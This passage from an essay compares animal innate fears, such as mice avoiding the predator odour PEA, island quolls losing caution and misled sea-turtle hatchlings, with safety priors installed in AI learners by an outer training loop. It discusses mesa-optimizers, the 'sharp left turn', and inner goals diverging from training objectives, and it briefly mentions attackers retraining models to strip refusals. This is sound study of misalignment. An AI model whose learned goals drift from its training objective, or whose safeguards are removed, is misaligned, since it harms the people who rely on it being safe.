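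Early experience can do more lasting damage to an innate preference. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of innate odor preference depends on spontaneous and experiential activities*, kept a tube scented with PEA in the cages of newborn mice for two weeks. At nine weeks, these mice no longer avoided PEA, although they still avoided another unpleasant smell. Mice exposed in the same way from day 24 to day 38 kept their aversion. Early exposure to attractive smells likewise removed the attraction, so the pups had not simply come to associate a bad smell with the comfort of the nest. Early exposure to PEA also changed the wiring of the olfactory bulbs, the brain's first relay for smell. Nerve fibres carrying the PEA signal ended in about five clusters in each bulb, compared with two or three in ordinary mice.

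So the genes produce the aversion only if the nest doesn't smell of predators, and wild nests rarely do. An outer loop could likewise produce a safety prior that depends on ordinary conditions early in a lifetime, and nobody would notice until a learner started life under different conditions. Tests that begin with a fully trained learner would miss this weakness.

Something that alters the brain directly can also alter an inborn fear. *Are single odorous components of a predator sufficient to elicit defensive behaviors* (2015) describes how rats and mice infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* become attracted to cat urine, which makes cats more likely to eat them and become infected. The closest parallel in machine learning is an attacker retraining a model to remove its refusals.

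### Prepared learning, tame islands and misleading lights

Primates may inherit a readiness to learn some fears rather than the fears themselves. In experiments published around 1990, Cook and Mineka showed videos of a frightened monkey to rhesus monkeys that had been raised in a laboratory and were not afraid of snakes. The videos were edited so that the same fearful reaction seemed to be aimed at either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers.

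Something similar may exist in people. Hoehl and colleagues reported in 2017 that the pupils of six-month-old babies widened more at pictures of spiders than of flowers, and more at pictures of snakes than of fish. Wider pupils indicate arousal, which is not the same as fear and does not show that a baby would avoid spiders or snakes.

Both experiments concern how a fear begins, so neither tests whether it lasts. A readiness to learn a fear also isn't a safety prior in the sense used here. The monkeys had no fear of snakes until they watched another monkey show it, so a monkey that met a snake alone would have had no protection. In a machine, the equivalent of this readiness would be a plasticity rule that forms some aversions after very little evidence.

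The outer loop itself can remove caution on islands without predators. In 2003, conservationists moved northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, from mainland Australia to an island without cats or dingoes. Jolly, Webb and Phillips reported in 2018 that mainland quolls and their captive-born offspring avoided the scents of both predators, but that island quolls, after only 13 generations, did not. The captive-born mainland quolls had never met a predator, which suggests that the mainland fear was inherited and that the island population had lost it.

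Other populations have kept such fears for much longer. *Pyrazine analogues from wolf urine induced unlearned fear in rats* (2017) cites earlier experiments in which compounds from wolf urine frightened deer on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, where wolves died out in the nineteenth century. Laboratory mice have kept their fear of foxes for about as long.

In all these cases, selection stops favoring caution because no animal meets the hazard, which makes $q$ zero in the formula for the selection coefficient, $s=qc$. The formula doesn't give the speed at which caution disappears, which depends on how much it reduces fitness, how much inherited variation the population has and how large a part chance plays. A quoll that is always on guard has less time to feed, whereas a caged mouse loses almost nothing by fearing foxes, and its inbred strain has very little variation for selection to act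 on. The quolls are probably the closer comparison for a designer who stops simulating hazards and continues to evolve robots for speed.

Sea turtles are the clearest case of wrong generalization. Hatchlings leave the nest at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. On a built-up coast they crawl inland towards the street lamps, where many die. Biologists call this an *evolutionary trap*, in which a cue that used to lead to safety now leads to harm. Nothing has overwritten the hatchlings' disposition, and they have no time to learn a better one during their first crawl. The delivery robot that inherited a preference for lit corridors fails in the same way.

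### The argument from fitness

The best-known argument from evolution concerns people. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. A robot that compares possible routes and picks the best one by an internal standard is a mesa-optimizer, but one that has only learned to veer away from hazards is not. The mesa-optimizer's internal standard may differ from the score that the outer loop used.

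Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies, including copies carried by relatives (inclusive fitness). It produced people who plan for food, sex, affection and status, but hardly anyone plans to maximize copies of their genes. Many people use contraception, and few men volunteer as sperm donors, although a donor can have dozens of children with very little effort. So an outer loop can succeed by its own measure and still produce a planner with other goals. The difference becomes visible once the planner has options its ancestors lacked. According to *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky rely on this failure in their arguments about AI. Soares adds that abilities may generalize to new situations much further than good behaviour does, a scenario known as the *sharp left turn*.

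One reply is that fitness was never the target. Suppose that in a sooty city dark moths leave four surviving offspring each and light moths leave three. If the population starts evenly divided, about 88% of moths are dark after seven generations. These numbers measure how strongly the birds and the soot favour dark wings. When the air clears, light moths leave more surviving offspring instead. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that fitness, under each of four definitions, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can be stated without it. On this view, selection favoured hunger, lust and attachment to children in our ancestors, and people still have all three.

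This is a fair correction to the idea that evolution tried to make people value fitness and failed, but it gives little reassurance to someone designing an outer loop. A designer who scores robots by the number of violations does have a single, constant target, yet the loop will still favour whatever traits lowered that number in the simulated environments. The robots inherit those traits, such as a dislike of low range-finder readings, rather than the target itself.

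Both sides largely agree that human drives have persisted and that some of them now affect reproduction differently. In machine learning terms, the drives generalized wrongly but were not overwritten. Those who call this a success focus on the drives themselves, while those who call it a failure focus on the consequences. The consequences matter more for a safety prior, because a robot that keeps its inherited dislike of dark corridors but still goes past the welding station causes just as many accidents as one that has lost that dislike.

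Others reply that people's imperfect drives have spread their genes extremely well, since there are now more than eight billion people. However, the recent growth came mainly from falling death rates, and many rich countries now have too few births to replace the parents. A species can also be numerous even if many of its members have no children, but a claim that robots are reliably safe has to cover the individual robots that turn out badly.

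*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* raises a different difficulty, which is that evolution also made bacteria and trees, and by many ways of counting they make up far more of life than people do. A tree has no plans that could depart from fitness. One can reasonably answer that only planners matter for this argument, but that leaves one species as the main evidence.

### Pope's objection and real outer loops

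Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy fails because developers don't train AI the way evolution produced people. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step per generation. Evolution can shape a brain's reward circuits, but it can't correct a particular brain that starts to learn something that lowers fitness. A developer who trains one large model adjusts it directly and can correct it at any time.

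Pope also rejects the comparison between people's ancestral environment and an AI's training. A person born today learns in the modern world from birth, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. On this view, ancient and modern people are separate training runs of similar systems.

These are good objections to using evolution to make predictions about an ordinary language model. They are much weaker for the learners discussed here, which come from an outer loop that sets up one learner after another, scores each and discards what it learned. Pope himself calls the mismatch between fitness and human values an "easily predicted consequence" of training on two levels. An inherited reward or plasticity rule also operates across separate training runs, since it guides a new learner each time, often in a new environment.

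Pope says that repeating evolution's result would require an inner learner whose objective leaves out what the developer cares about, roughly a billion times as much optimization in the inner learner as in the outer loop, and no supervision during the learner's lifetime. A designer can avoid some of these conditions. An inherited reward can include a penalty for harm, and the outer loop can count violations at every step instead of only counting descendants. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate by Zack M. Davis, the optimist similarly argues that evolution's feedback was sparse, while developers can supply as much as they like, and that dense feedback leaves less room for surprising solutions.

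The imbalance in optimization is harder to avoid for a learner that never stops. Pope thought a gap of several orders of magnitude was implausible, because such training wastes compute. That may be true while the outer loop is running, but the learner keeps updating after the outer loop ends. At two updates per second, a robot would pass a billion updates in about 16 years.

Natural selection scores animals over their whole reproductive lives, which is an advantage over most artificial outer loops, which stop much earlier. But harm that appears after an animal has finished reproducing has little effect on which genes spread. Biologists use this kind of short-horizon bias to explain part of ageing. A safety prior tested for a few thousand steps and then used for years has a similar problem, except that the unscored period makes up nearly all of the time it is in use.

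### Can an outer loop point to a concept?

The designer may want learners to avoid harm in general, not just collisions. Evolution might have solved a similar problem if people inherit a fear of death or a concern for their families. Proponents of *shard theory*, which explains human values as products of reinforcement acting on simple inborn rewards, argue that evolution could not have instilled such a fear or concern directly.

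People form the concept of death after birth, in a pattern of connections that differs from one person to the next, so genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Such a circuit could not rely on a fixed location either, because brains differ too much. For example, people blind from birth use parts of the brain very differently from sighted people. A circuit wired to the usual location of the idea of "another person" would miss it in them, yet they care about others. Genes can specify circuits attached to things that have a predictable place, such as a smell receptor (like the one for PEA), a pain signal or the general settings of the learning system.

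Evolution keeps the variants that work, so genes can build a spine without first examining a finished one. This is one objection to the argument, but the argument concerns what evolution could find, and a learned concept, unlike a spine, doesn't develop in the same place in every animal. A better objection is that genes can use signals from inside the body as well as from the eyes and nose. Animals regulated hunger, temperature and injury long before they had large brains, and a learning brain can receive those signals too. Pain therefore gives evolution a fixed signal for damage to the animal itself. The animal has no equally direct signal for damage to others and has to infer it from sounds, faces or smells.

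Inborn detectors can also help a concept to form. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees and learns what that thing looks like. The crude detector is needed only briefly, until the learned concept takes over. Usually the gosling learns to recognize its mother, but goslings hatched in front of a person have followed the person instead. Outer-loop training could do the same for a robot by giving it an inborn response to collisions and cries of alarm, from which it would learn a broader concept of harm. If the first examples were misleading, the robot would learn the wrong concept, and the inborn detector might no longer be able to correct it.

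Critics from behaviour genetics object that abstract values run in families, and ask how genes could affect opinions about abstract concepts if they can't reach the concepts themselves. A 2015 meta-analysis by Polderman and colleagues covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, and found an average heritability of 49%. Studies of political values give about 40%, and moral and religious values are heritable too.

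Genes could influence political views indirectly. Mathematical ability is heritable even though genes don't encode algebra. Similarly, genes that make someone more sensitive to risk or to other people's approval would also make some political ideas more attractive than others. But Fuentes and Bird (2022) stress that heritability is a correlation, and that it doesn't measure the relative contributions of nature and nurture or the variation that genes cause.

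Heritability also measures only how much genes contribute to differences between individuals, so it can't detect a disposition that everybody shares. Genes build arms, but having two arms has a heritability close to zero because most exceptions come from accidents. An inborn aversion to harm that every learner had to the same degree would also have a heritability of zero. The twin studies show that genes have some influence on abstract values, but not whether genes can attach a motive directly to a learned concept.

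For machines, the difficulty of attaching a reward or penalty to a learned concept depends on what the learner inherits. Agents that start each lifetime with random weights, as in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, face the same problem as the gosling. The outer loop can reward or penalize signals with a fixed place in the input, but a concept of harm would form in a different place in each agent. But an artificial outer loop can set every weight, whereas a genome of about three billion letters can't list the strengths of the roughly hundred trillion connections in a human brain. If learners inherit trained features and keep them fixed, as in the method of Javed and White, a concept can occupy the same place in every learner, and the designer can attach a penalty to it.

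That would overcome the obstacle, but a frozen concept of harm can't expand to include new kinds of harm. If the learner is allowed to revise the concept, the penalty stays attached to the old place while the meaning of that place changes. Wang and colleagues' reward had a milder form of this problem in the version that relied on learned estimates.

### What one natural history can support

The animal experiments show that an outer loop can install avoidance that works before any learning. They also show that this avoidance can persist, give way to a reward, disappear when selection stops, or misfire when a cue's meaning changes. They can't be used to estimate how often each outcome would occur in robots, because biologists chose species and smells that interested them, not a representative sample of outer loops.

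The human case provides even less evidence. If evolution counts as one run of an outer loop that ended in failure, the method used earlier to bound failure rates from clean tests, applied here to a failure, rules out only failure rates below 5%. If the run had succeeded, the method would have ruled out only rates above 95%. Counting other species adds less evidence than it seems to, because they share most of their history and, as far as anyone knows, none of them makes plans as people do.

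Natural selection didn't select people or wild animals for harmlessness either, so the violence of wild animals is no evidence that an outer loop can't install a disposition against harming others. Animal breeding is a closer test, and the two characters in *The Standard Analogy* draw opposite lessons from it. The optimist points to loyal dogs. The pessimist cites attempts to breed insects for small populations, which produced insects that ate larvae instead of limiting their own breeding, and hens selected for laying the most eggs in a shared coop, which bullied their neighbours and made them lay less. The hens failed for much the same reason as Wang and colleagues' selfish players, since the breeders scored each bird on its own output and ignored its effect on the others.

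Dogs are the better precedent for a designer who does score harm, but breeders select them in every generation, and owners train them throughout their lives. Dingoes had neither this selection nor this training for most of their history. They descend from dogs that people brought to Australia more than 3,000 years ago, and they now live largely as wild predators. They show that the descendants of domesticated animals aren't necessarily tame, but not how quickly tameness fades without selection, because it is uncertain how tame those first dogs were.
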